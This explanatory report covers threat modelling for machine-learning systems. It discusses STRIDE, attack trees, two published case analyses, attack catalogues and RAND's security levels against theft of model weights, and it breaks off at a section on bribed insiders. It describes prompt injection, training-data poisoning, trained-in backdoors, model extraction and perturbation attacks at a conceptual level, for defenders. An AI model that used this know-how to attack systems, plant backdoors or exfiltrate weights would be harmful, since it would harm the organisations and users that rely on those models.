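# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: model theft, data leakage, supply-chain risk and the cost of red-teaming

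## How threat modelling works, and what a machine-learning system adds to it

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, what a system has to protect, who might attack it, by what route and at what cost, and which defences to choose. The result, a threat model, may be a sketch with a page of notes or a long document, and it is most useful to engineers while the design is still easy to change. The practice was first developed for conventional software, and two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, wrote its best-known checklist in 1999.

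A machine-learning system also needs threat modelling. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning model runs on weights. These are a large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the model gives useful answers on example data. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model. This gives attackers new things to steal and some new ways to get at them. Most of what surrounds the model is still ordinary web servers, databases and staff laptops, with the usual weaknesses.

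In this report, an asset is anything worth protecting, such as weights, training data, customer data or the availability of the service. An attacker is anyone who might harm an asset, including an employee with a valid password. An attack vector is a distinct route by which an attacker can reach an asset.

### The four questions

Most current threat modelling is based on four questions. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says they were drafted between 2006 and 2014 and defends their exact wording. For example, people often change "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?", and he objects that a team then feels obliged to review the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change.

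Teams usually answer that question with a data-flow diagram. It shows processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), external entities (people, or code outside the team's control) and the data flows that connect them. Practitioners later added the trust boundary, as *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) recounts. A trust boundary, drawn as a dotted line, marks where data or control passes between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees.

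Drawing the diagram already exposes mistakes. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) works through an invented company whose salespeople send accounting files to a central server for analysis. The first diagram showed data entering the analysis database and never leaving it, because the customer had not mentioned who would read the results. The revised diagram added a reader, since an attacker could well come in by that route, even if a designer might call the reader out of scope. It also removed the company's own software from the salespeople's side of the boundary, leaving only outside parties there, because an attacker need not use the company's program.

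The question "What can go wrong?" is harder to answer, because analysts without guidance list whatever they happen to remember. Shostack, who taught threat modelling to Microsoft's product teams, found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. He used STRIDE, Kohnfelder and Garg's checklist of six categories, each of which is the violation of a property that a secure system should have. The examples below come from Shostack's teaching chart.

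| Threat | Property it violates | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonates someone or something | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifies data or code | Altering a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denies having done something | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposes information to people with no right to it | Publishing a customer list on a website |
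| Denial of service | Availability | Stops or degrades the service | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gains powers without permission | Running commands on a machine from across the internet |

Not every threat applies to every element. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, a process faces all six threats, a data store or data flow faces tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity faces spoofing and repudiation. The number of element-threat pairs still grows quickly. A modest diagram with four processes, three stores, three external entities and ten flows has 24 + 9 + 6 + 30 = 69 pairs to consider. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its failure to rank threats or describe the attacker.

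Checking each element separately can also miss problems that arise when elements are combined. Two secure systems can become insecure when someone connects them, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Similarly, a program that was not designed for the internet acquires new problems once someone connects it. Hernan and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a whole system is safe by showing that each part is safe, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports the same caveat from a trial of STRIDE on a testbed for power-grid measurement equipment.

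Attack trees bring the attacker back in. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, takes the example of a safe. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe, and the branches are ways of reaching it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so as to open it later. Some branches are alternatives (OR nodes). Others are steps that the attacker must complete together (AND nodes), so to overhear the combination someone must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. Once the analyst has put a price on the lowest branches, the rest follows by arithmetic:

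- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its children

In Schneier's illustrative figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribery. Strengthening one branch raises the cost of an attack only to that of the next cheapest branch, which a team can easily forget when the strengthened branch is the one it finds interesting. The figures also have to reflect which attacks a particular attacker would consider, since organised criminals will consider bribery and blackmail but bored graduate students usually won't.

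The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Eliminating the risk can be the cheapest option. In Shostack's example, a signup process collects photographs of identity documents that the firm never uses again, so the sensible response is to stop collecting them.

Choosing among answers requires some ranking of the threats. The usual measure, and the one from which formulas for security spending start, is expected loss:

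expected loss = probability of a successful attack × the damage it would do

A 2% chance per year of a theft that would cost $5 million gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues against ranking threats by expected loss for very large AI services. A behaviour that appears once in a million interactions may appear thousands of times a day worldwide, and multiplying a severe harm by a tiny probability produces false comfort. It advises setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. Part of the problem is that the probability is measured per interaction. At two billion interactions a day, one in a million means 2,000 events a day, and an expected loss calculated per year would include them all. The objection is stronger where nobody can estimate the probability, as is often the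 case with a new kind of attack on a model.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?", but Hernan and colleagues say there are no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, asks only whether the job was "good enough". A team can check that it has a diagram, found threats and fixed them. Over time, it can also check whether testers and incident reports turn up fewer or less severe problems.

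### Three kinds of testing

People who work on AI often use the terms "evaluation", "penetration test" and "red-teaming" loosely. Routine evaluation runs a prepared set of tests and counts how often the system passes. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined target, mostly through known types of weakness, and it produces a list of weaknesses to fix. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, adapting as they learn, as a real opponent would. An industry glossary entry, NHI Mgmt Group's *Red Teaming*, distinguishes it from routine testing by this assumption of an intelligent opponent. The entry adds that red-teaming can discover failures but cannot prove safety.

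Definitions of red-teaming vary. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which would exclude a laboratory's own staff. CSET's *What does AI red teaming actually mean*, from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that some experts consider typing hostile prompts into a chatbot closer to stress-testing than to red-teaming in the older sense. The distinction matters to anyone paying for the work, because a team that only types prompts won't find out whether a stolen password gives access to the model's weights.

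### The pipeline and its trust boundaries

A firm that trains a language model and sells access to it might collect data from websites, data vendors and its own customers, and store it as a dataset. A training process, which often starts from a model that someone else has trained, reads the dataset and writes a weights file. Servers load that file and run the model. Customers' software sends queries to the model and receives answers through an interface called an API. An application such as a help-desk assistant combines the user's question with the operator's instructions and perhaps some company documents, sends them to the API as one prompt, and shows the answer to the user or acts on it.

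| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What the owner cannot take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sources to data collection | Documents, images, records | That nobody has tampered with them |
| Suppliers to training | Ready-made models, software packages, rented machines | That they contain no hostile code or hidden behaviour |
| Training to storage to serving | The weights file | That only the right people and machines can copy it |
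| Customers to the API | Queries in, answers out | That the customer wants only the answers |
| Users and documents to the application's prompt | Text from several authors | That the model will obey only the operator |

An analyst of conventional software would draw the API boundary without being told to. The boundary at data collection is easier to miss, because it may lie in another organisation and the data may have crossed it months earlier. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, tell engineers to count training data stores as part of the system and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its provider. In their example, a company gathers oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website through a flaw in its database software can then shape what the company's model learns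 without touching the company's own machines.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, traces how an attacker who controls one asset gains some control, usually weaker, over the assets that depend on it. For example, someone who can change the training dataset at will can influence the resulting model but cannot dictate its weights. The paper identifies eight types of AI asset. Besides datasets and model parameters, they include the results of the firm's own tests, which would show a thief where the model is weak. A practical obstacle, according to the paper, is that training from scratch is so expensive that developers use datasets and models from elsewhere, with little or no view of how the suppliers made them.

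The boundary inside the application has no close counterpart in well-built conventional software, which keeps untrusted input apart from instructions. A language model receives both in a single stream of text. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right, and reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. STRIDE has long been weak at finding such failures, and AI systems have more connections between components than usual.

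Analysts disagree about how far to trust data flows that stay inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare study, drew eight boundaries and assumed that flows within each were secure. Hernan and colleagues were more wary, because a database that the analyst assumes is on the same machine may be on another. Their caution suits machine learning better, because a log well inside the firm's defences may hold conversations partly written by outsiders. If the firm later trains a model on that log, those outsiders will have supplied some of the training data.

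### What the attacker knows

A model's exposure to attack depends partly on what the attacker knows about it. With white-box access, an attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read answers. Grey-box access covers partial knowledge, such as knowing which published model a firm started from but not how the firm altered it. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates an attacker's knowledge from their capabilities. This is useful because someone who can slip pages into a training set may know nothing about the model trained on them.

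An attacker's access can change during an attack. An attacker who copies the weights goes from black-box to white-box access. Marshall and colleagues warn that a customer who trains a substitute on the model's answers can develop new attacks offline, then use them on the original. A firm that publishes its weights gives everyone white-box access. Under the conventional security principle of open design, designers assume that attackers already have the source code and specifications. A defence that works only while the model is a black box depends on all the other defences that protect the weights.

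### A rule for sorting risks

To separate the new risks from the familiar ones, we can imagine replacing the model with a hand-written program that does the same job and ask whether the attack would still work.

- If the attack works as before and takes the same thing, it is an ordinary attack on ordinary software. An intruder exploits a flaw in the application's web server and reads customers' billing records.
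- If the method still works but the thing taken would not exist without a trained model, it is an ordinary attack on a new asset. An intruder with an employee's password copies the weights file.
- If the method no longer makes sense, the attack is possible only because the target has learned from data. A customer sends the model well-chosen queries and gets back a private passage from its training set.

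Other schemes divide the attacks differently. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use two groups, conventional vulnerabilities and AI-based ones, and put model theft in the second. The healthcare study uses three: conventional attacks, attacks on the underlying model, and "conversational" attacks that work through the text a model reads. This report treats weights theft separately because the defence is familiar. Access controls, encryption and logging protect a weights file much as they protect any other secret file, though it may be worth far more and attract a better-equipped thief. Attacks on what the model has learned need defences in the training process or in the answers that the API returns, and these are less certain. NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs available in cryptography, so the case for many of the defences is that they have appeared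 to work in practice.

Marshall and colleagues list eleven threats and look for a "traditional parallel" to each. Many of the parallels fit well, but they fail at about the point where the attack depends on learning. They compare a model that a malicious contractor has trained to misbehave with a compromised software update, which fits. Their parallel for copying a model through its answers is a strained mixture of tampering and information disclosure, and it ends in a question mark. They refer attacks that reveal whether a given person's record was in the training data to the privacy team.

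Real attacks often combine several steps, and the rule works best when applied to each step separately. In the oil-futures example, the website break-in is an ordinary attack, and only the corruption of the model depends on machine learning. It may be cheapest to stop the attack at the website.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. It is text in a model's input that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of its operator or user. Databases have had a similar problem for decades, when software pastes a stranger's text into a command, but programmers can prevent that by passing the text separately. A language model offers no equally firm separation, and it follows instructions because of its training. Prompt injection therefore belongs with the attacks that depend on learning, even though an ordinary measure, such as limiting what the application may do, can contain much of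 the damage.

None of this ranks the risks. Marshall and colleagues judged it easier to compromise the software beneath a model than to attack the learning directly, but in the same document they called data poisoning, the corruption of training data, the greatest security threat in machine learning. The claims are compatible because the first is about how much effort an attack takes and the second is about defenders lacking the means to detect it. The judgement about effort dates from 2019, before assistants that read email and act on plain sentences were widely used. To attack such an assistant, someone may need only to write a paragraph where the assistant will find it, so analysts have to compare the effort of the two kinds of attack afresh for each system.

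In an evasion attack, an attacker crafts an input to make a model err. Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling* lists evasion alongside model theft, recovery of training data, poisoning and supply-chain attacks. The cases that follow cover theft, leakage and suppliers, but not evasion.

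## Applying STRIDE to two machine-learning systems

Two published analyses show how STRIDE works on systems that contain a trained model. In 2020 a security blogger built a small image classifier, Husky AI, in order to attack it, and wrote a threat model first. In 2025 two researchers analysed a hospital system that uses readings from patients' sensors to support medical decisions. A leaked model could do a hospital great harm but would hardly have affected the blogger.

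### Husky AI

Husky AI predicts whether a picture shows a husky. Its author collected training images through the Bing search service, wrote the training code in a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) and put the model behind a public API. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* lists six core assets: the images, the API, the stored model file, the notebook, the Bing access key, and the SSH keys engineers use to log in to the machines remotely.

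The author drew the system in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which generated a list of 96 threats. Engineers often complain that the tool produces too much noise. The author found the list repetitive but useful for catching threats that people forget. The published appendix has 19 threats, most with a STRIDE category, the state of the defences and an idea for a test.

About half of the 19 attacks would work unchanged if a hand-written program replaced the classifier. An intruder could still steal SSH keys, crash the image-processing code with a malformed file or slip hostile code into a third-party library. An attacker who can edit the notebook could add code that records keystrokes, as with any script that engineers run. The author judged the notebook adequately protected because an attacker would first have to break into the experiment environment. The defence against hostile libraries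 was only partial. It relied on checking that downloads came from the right server, and the author left open whether anyone should review the code.

The model file is a newer kind of asset, but the author accepted the risk of theft because only GitHub's upload limit had prevented publication of the weights. The author was more concerned about tampering. An intruder could retrain the model to include a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and swap in the altered file. The author called the existing defence weak and considered signing the file and recording its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Repudiation, which teams often forget, also applies here. If an engineer denies having replaced the model in production, the team needs a log that proves otherwise, and Husky AI had no such defence.

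To tamper with the images on disk, an intruder must first gain access to the disk, as in any break-in. The altered images then change what the model learns. Husky AI did not train on the pictures its users uploaded, so attackers could not poison it through the API. However, they could keep submitting pictures until the model called something else a husky, or alter an existing picture until its label changed. Limiting the number of queries would have slowed them down, but the author had not yet added a limit.

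The author postponed analysing model inversion and membership inference, perhaps until a more complex version of the classifier. Model inversion reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, and membership inference reveals whether a given record was in the training set. Leaving them out was reasonable for husky pictures, since an attacker would recover only what anyone can find with a search engine, but it would be a serious omission for a system trained on medical records.

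### A hospital system

Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), analysed a system in which sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A phone app relays the readings to the hospital's central software, which keeps the medical records and queries a model for predictions. The researchers assumed that the hospital trains and runs the model itself. Their data-flow diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and twenty-five data flows. Fourteen of these elements belong to the machine-learning part.

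Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an external entity, to which STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation, so an analyst who follows the scheme never considers whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew a model registry, which holds the model's versions and settings. They treated it as a data store because, like a database, it responds to queries but does not normally start a connection. The threats to a data store then apply, including tampering and information disclosure, and the researchers counted repudiation among them. They drew data engineering (cleaning and labelling), training, tuning and performance monitoring as separate processes.

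Working through the machine-learning elements, they found 18 threats. Ten were conventional and eight were adversarial, meaning that they target the model, its algorithm or its data. Both kinds can affect a single element. For example, the central software sends patient data to the model through a flow called "query":

- Tampering with the flow means changing the patient's data slightly so that the model gives a wrong prediction, which is an evasion attack.
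- Information disclosure means eavesdropping on the patient's data, as on any network.
- Denial of service means flooding the registry with requests so that doctors get no predictions.

The eavesdropper may also use the recorded queries and predictions to train a substitute model in preparation for an evasion attack. An attacker who wants to copy a model through its answers may first have to get round a query limit by conventional means. An analyst who lists conventional and adversarial attacks separately can miss such combinations.

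The analysis is probably weakest on insiders. Jaal and Bahsi drew six security boundaries, three of them around machine-learning elements, and excluded anything that stays inside one. They did not trust the flow of labelled data into training, because different teams may handle it and an attacker who wants to poison the model would target it. But they trusted the flow from training to tuning because they assumed the hospital's procedures protect it, so the analysis does not cover a dishonest employee who swaps the model at that point. Two of the four experts who reviewed the results said that it omitted insiders or rogue employees.

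### The threats side by side

The table combines the main threats from both analyses. Jaal and Bahsi identified threats but did not propose defences, so the defences in the last column come from the Husky AI analysis, the guide by Marshall and colleagues, and ordinary security practice.

| Threat | STRIDE category | Asset | Ordinary or specific to models | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | Information disclosure | Model file or registry | Ordinary attack on a new asset | Access control, encryption, logging |
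| Altering or replacing the model | Tampering | Model file or registry | Ordinary attack on a new asset; a trained-in backdoor is specific to models | Signed files, hashes checked before loading |
| Denying a change to the model | Repudiation | Model file | Ordinary attack on a new asset | Logs that tie each change to a person |
| Altering training images or records | Tampering | Training data | Ordinary break-in, then an effect specific to models | Restricted access, hashes, checks for unusual data |
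| Posing as the data-engineering process to send false labels | Spoofing | Training data | Ordinary impersonation, then an effect specific to models | Authentication between services |
| Editing the notebook to steal data | Tampering, information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Notebook | Ordinary | Restricted access to the experiment environment |
| Compromising a library | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Software | Ordinary | Verified downloads, code review |
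| Eavesdropping on queries | Information disclosure | Patient data | Ordinary | Encryption in transit |
| Flooding the model with requests | Denial of service | Availability of predictions | Ordinary | Authentication, query limits |
| Altering an input slightly to change the answer | Disputed | Correctness of predictions | Specific to models | Query limits, training on hostile examples |
| Membership inference | Information disclosure | Privacy of training data | Specific to models | Training methods that limit any one record's influence |

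The entry marked "disputed" is a perturbation attack, an evasion attack in which someone changes an input slightly. Embrace The Red places most machine-learning attacks in STRIDE easily but reports trouble with this one, calling it spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix. Jaal and Bahsi call it tampering. Marshall and colleagues compare the targeted version to elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model. They compare a version that produces random errors to denial of service.

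The disagreement does not matter once the attack is listed, because the defences are the same under any heading. But it suggests that an analyst who starts from the headings might miss the attack.

### Why analysts miss perturbation attacks

In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, January 2020), a review of Microsoft's new guidance, Adam Shostack wrote that he would not generally expect people using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks unless they had special training. Microsoft's example was an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model changes its finding from normal to abnormal. Microsoft had said that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because anyone who alters an X-ray must still get it back into the hospital's image store, which requires write permission.

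From his sketch, an analyst with no knowledge of machine learning would see that someone might tamper with stored X-rays, and would restrict access to the store. The analyst would probably not guess that a change too faint for a doctor to notice could reverse the model's finding. Husky AI is a harder case because its API accepts pictures from anyone. The attacker tampers only with their own picture and needs no more permission than an ordinary user has.

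Both analyses include perturbation attacks, but they still support Shostack. Embrace The Red's author already knew of these attacks and had to find a category for them afterwards. Jaal and Bahsi consulted Microsoft's guide and an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for lists of adversarial attacks. Neither analysis shows any sign that STRIDE alone led to the discovery.

### Better questions, or better definitions

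Microsoft's guide, which appeared two months before Shostack's post, offers a partial remedy. Marshall and colleagues wrote it so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss the new threats without having to learn each other's jobs. It supplies questions for a design review, including these:

- If someone poisoned the training data, how would the team know?
- Does the model return raw confidence scores, which an outsider could record and use to duplicate it?
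- If the model's outputs were wrong but caused no error reports, how would anyone notice?
- Could the team return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it?

An engineer who has never heard of a perturbation attack can still ask these questions, and a vague answer is a reason to consult someone who knows about such attacks. One question, whether the training algorithm can withstand hostile inputs "on a mathematical level", requires an expert to answer.

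Shostack welcomed the guide but thought its emphasis on review could lead teams to leave threat modelling until just before launch. He suggested putting the questions in the future tense, so that teams ask them while the design can still change, and added one about how the team will bring in each new source of data. He also noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, and found very little about bias.

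Mauri and Damiani objected in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) that Microsoft's guide starts from a list of known attacks and never defines what security means for a machine-learning asset. Their method instead begins by defining the six properties that STRIDE threats violate. Integrity, for instance, means that no unauthorised person can change or add to the information used or produced during the model's life. Availability means that the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise.

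The definition of confidentiality is the most exact. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Remove one record *e*, put a random record *r* in its place, and train a second model *F′* on the result:

*f′* = *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}

The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer no more about *e* than they could by observing *F′*. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fail this test because they give each new input the label of the closest training example. The training set is therefore part of the model, and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

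With these definitions, the analyst takes each asset, works out how it could fail, and looks up which properties the failure would violate and which STRIDE threats correspond to them. Mauri and Damiani applied this method to a solar-energy company's system for predicting equipment failures. For the stream of training data, the relevant threats were spoofing and tampering. An attacker could tamper by injecting false readings or by changing the labels on genuine ones. The analyst could rule out injected readings because the devices that recorded the data also signed it. But the company's own platform added the labels later, so the signatures did not protect them, and a team that noted only that the training data was signed would have missed this.

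The paper's ranking of the two threats is less convincing. It uses DREAD, which scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10 and averages the scores. Spoofing came to (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0 and tampering to 4.4. Mauri and Damiani concede that DREAD scores are subjective and can be inconsistent, so a gap of 0.4 is weak evidence of which threat to fix first.

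Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, extended the method with failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure from safety engineering. For each asset, a team lists its functions, the ways it could fail to perform them and the consequences. When they applied this to the solar company's trained model, they found that an attacker with access to the platform could move the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, which would double the delay and make its predictions out of date.

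STRIDE-AI only partly answers Shostack's objection. The stranger who uploads a doctored picture to Husky AI is allowed to use the API, changes nobody else's data and receives an answer that the model really produced, so authorisation, integrity and authenticity all seem intact. Availability is the closest match, since a wrong label is hardly a useful output. But an analyst would have to ask whether outputs remain useful when someone chooses the input to defeat the model, and an analyst who thinks to ask that probably knows about the attack already. The 2021 paper lists perturbation attacks in a column of known attacks taken from the literature.

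### What attack catalogues add

Analysts can use a checklist to make sure they look at every part of a system, and a catalogue to find attacks they may not know about. The three widely used catalogues suit different purposes.

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how). It draws on real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. The September 2025 update (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. It also introduced a "maturity" field that grades the evidence for each technique, which helps a team that cannot defend against everything to set priorities. A grade of "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The May 2026 edition (MITRE, 2026)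 has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, a security training body, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies, probably because it includes sub-techniques. Mauri and Damiani called such catalogues static, which seems unfair to ATLAS given how quickly it has grown, but a catalogue still cannot show which attacks apply to a particular system.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev explained in a presentation that the 2025 edition added an index so that other documents can refer to a particular attack or defence. The taxonomy is most useful for settling what terms mean and for checking which kinds of attacker a threat model has left out.

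The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes shorter lists for application developers. The latest edition for language models, published in August 2026, lists prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third (OWASP, 2026). Excessive agency means giving a model more tools or permissions than its job requires. A separate list, from December 2025, covers agents, models that act with some independence.

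These lists can mislead anyone whose system they were not written for. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records that OWASP dropped model theft from the language-model list in 2025, so a laboratory that relied on the list might overlook the theft of its own weights. The list would also give Husky AI's author little help with doctored pictures. ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy would be a better starting point for both.

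The 2026 edition is the first for which OWASP compared its members' votes with records of incidents. The project collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the vote made up three-quarters of each risk's weight and the incidents one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, false output that people or software act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents.

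OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to effective defences. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks or had no reason to report them to a public database. The counts also depend on which databases the project used. ReversingLabs reports that these were vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, which could well contain many cases of misinformation. The incident records are a useful check on what practitioners believe, but they do not measure how often each attack succeeds.

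### Do these methods find more real flaws?

These works provide limited evidence. Jaal and Bahsi had no authoritative list of the hospital system's threats to check theirs against, so they surveyed four experts from their professional networks. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, but this does not show much about how many the analysis missed. Mauri and Damiani demonstrated STRIDE-AI on one company's system but did not have analysts apply plain STRIDE to the same system. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a STRIDE analysis with experiments on a pedestrian-detection system. The experiments tested how well defences work against several attacks and how much they reduce performance, not whether STRIDE finds flaws that another method would miss.

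In a fair comparison, several groups of analysts would each apply a different method to the same system, which would contain flaws the organisers already knew about. The organisers would then count the flaws each group found, its false alarms and the hours it spent. Researchers have compared methods on ordinary software. For example, Jaal and Bahsi cite a study that applied STRIDE and LINDDUN, a method for privacy threats, to electronic health records.

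A team can test its own threat model. Embrace The Red pairs most of the Husky AI threats with a possible attack, such as retraining the stored model with a backdoor and seeing whether anyone can prove who did it. Tests like this show whether a listed threat is real and whether the defence works. Testers also need time to attack the system without following the list, so that they can find threats nobody listed.

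## Theft of weights and know-how by intruders and insiders

Husky AI's author could accept the theft of the model file because a thief would gain little from it, but a company that sells access to a large language model can't accept losing its weights that way. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) worked out who might steal weights, how they might do it, and how much security it would take to stop each kind of thief. Two reports from 2026 build on RAND's five security levels. The first deals with the strongest attackers and the second with the theft of know-how.

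### Why weights are an unusual asset

A leading model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. RAND quotes estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights doesn't need the computers, training data and methods required to reproduce them, only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, or design. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

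The owner of stolen weights cannot disable them the way it can cancel a stolen password, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. The owner may not even notice the theft, because the original stays in place. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

The owner also loses control over how people use the model. Many safeguards are part of the weights, and a thief could strip them out and redistribute the modified model, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. The developer's monitoring of customers doesn't cover the stolen copy, which runs on someone else's machines.

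Weights are easier to defend because the files are very large, a firm can keep them in a few places, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full. By contrast, many engineers have to know the architecture, which is small enough to memorise, and much of the training data comes from public sources. RAND therefore concentrated on the weights as the asset a firm has the best chance of protecting.

### Thirty-eight routes and five grades of attacker

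RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed an attack vector if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several knew of unpublished cases. The resulting list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the firm has not yet patched |
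| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a backdoor in an authentication product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Copying the model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
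| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a vendor that holds information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Stealing model weights mostly involves ordinary attacks on a new kind of asset. Only five of the 38 attack methods are specific to AI, and one of those five is the exploitation of ordinary flaws in machine-learning software.

RAND grades attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Experts rated the feasibility of each of the 38 attack vectors for each grade on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives 190 scores. A score roughly represents the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the grade would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. It accounts for whether the weakness is likely to exist, whether the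 attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.

The scores are estimates based on expert opinion, not measured frequencies. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND took a rough centre of their opinions, overruling any that documented attacks contradicted. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical, human and supply-chain attacks and about what states can do, so the scores are least certain for the attackers who matter most to a leading laboratory.

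A low score can also understate the risk, because it covers only one operation. If twenty independent groups each try an attack with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Each branch of an attack tree should carry the extra cost to the particular attacker, which the defender seldom knows. A market price, as in Schneier's example of the safe, may not match that cost. RAND cites an estimate that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a state that has already paid for one can use it again for very little.

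### What the five levels require

A security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop attackers of the corresponding grade. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it addresses scored above 1, then adjusted the lists with the experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs for sensitive files, multifactor login, software updates |
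| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A restricted software interface to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, processors that protect weights while in use, four layers |
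| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Eight of the vectors scored 1 for the three lower grades of attacker but higher for states. A firm worried only about criminals can leave those eight out, but if it later decides it is a target for states, it has to add defences it may never have considered.

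RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

### A bribed employee at each level

Suppose a competitor bribes an engineer who has legitimate access to the weights.

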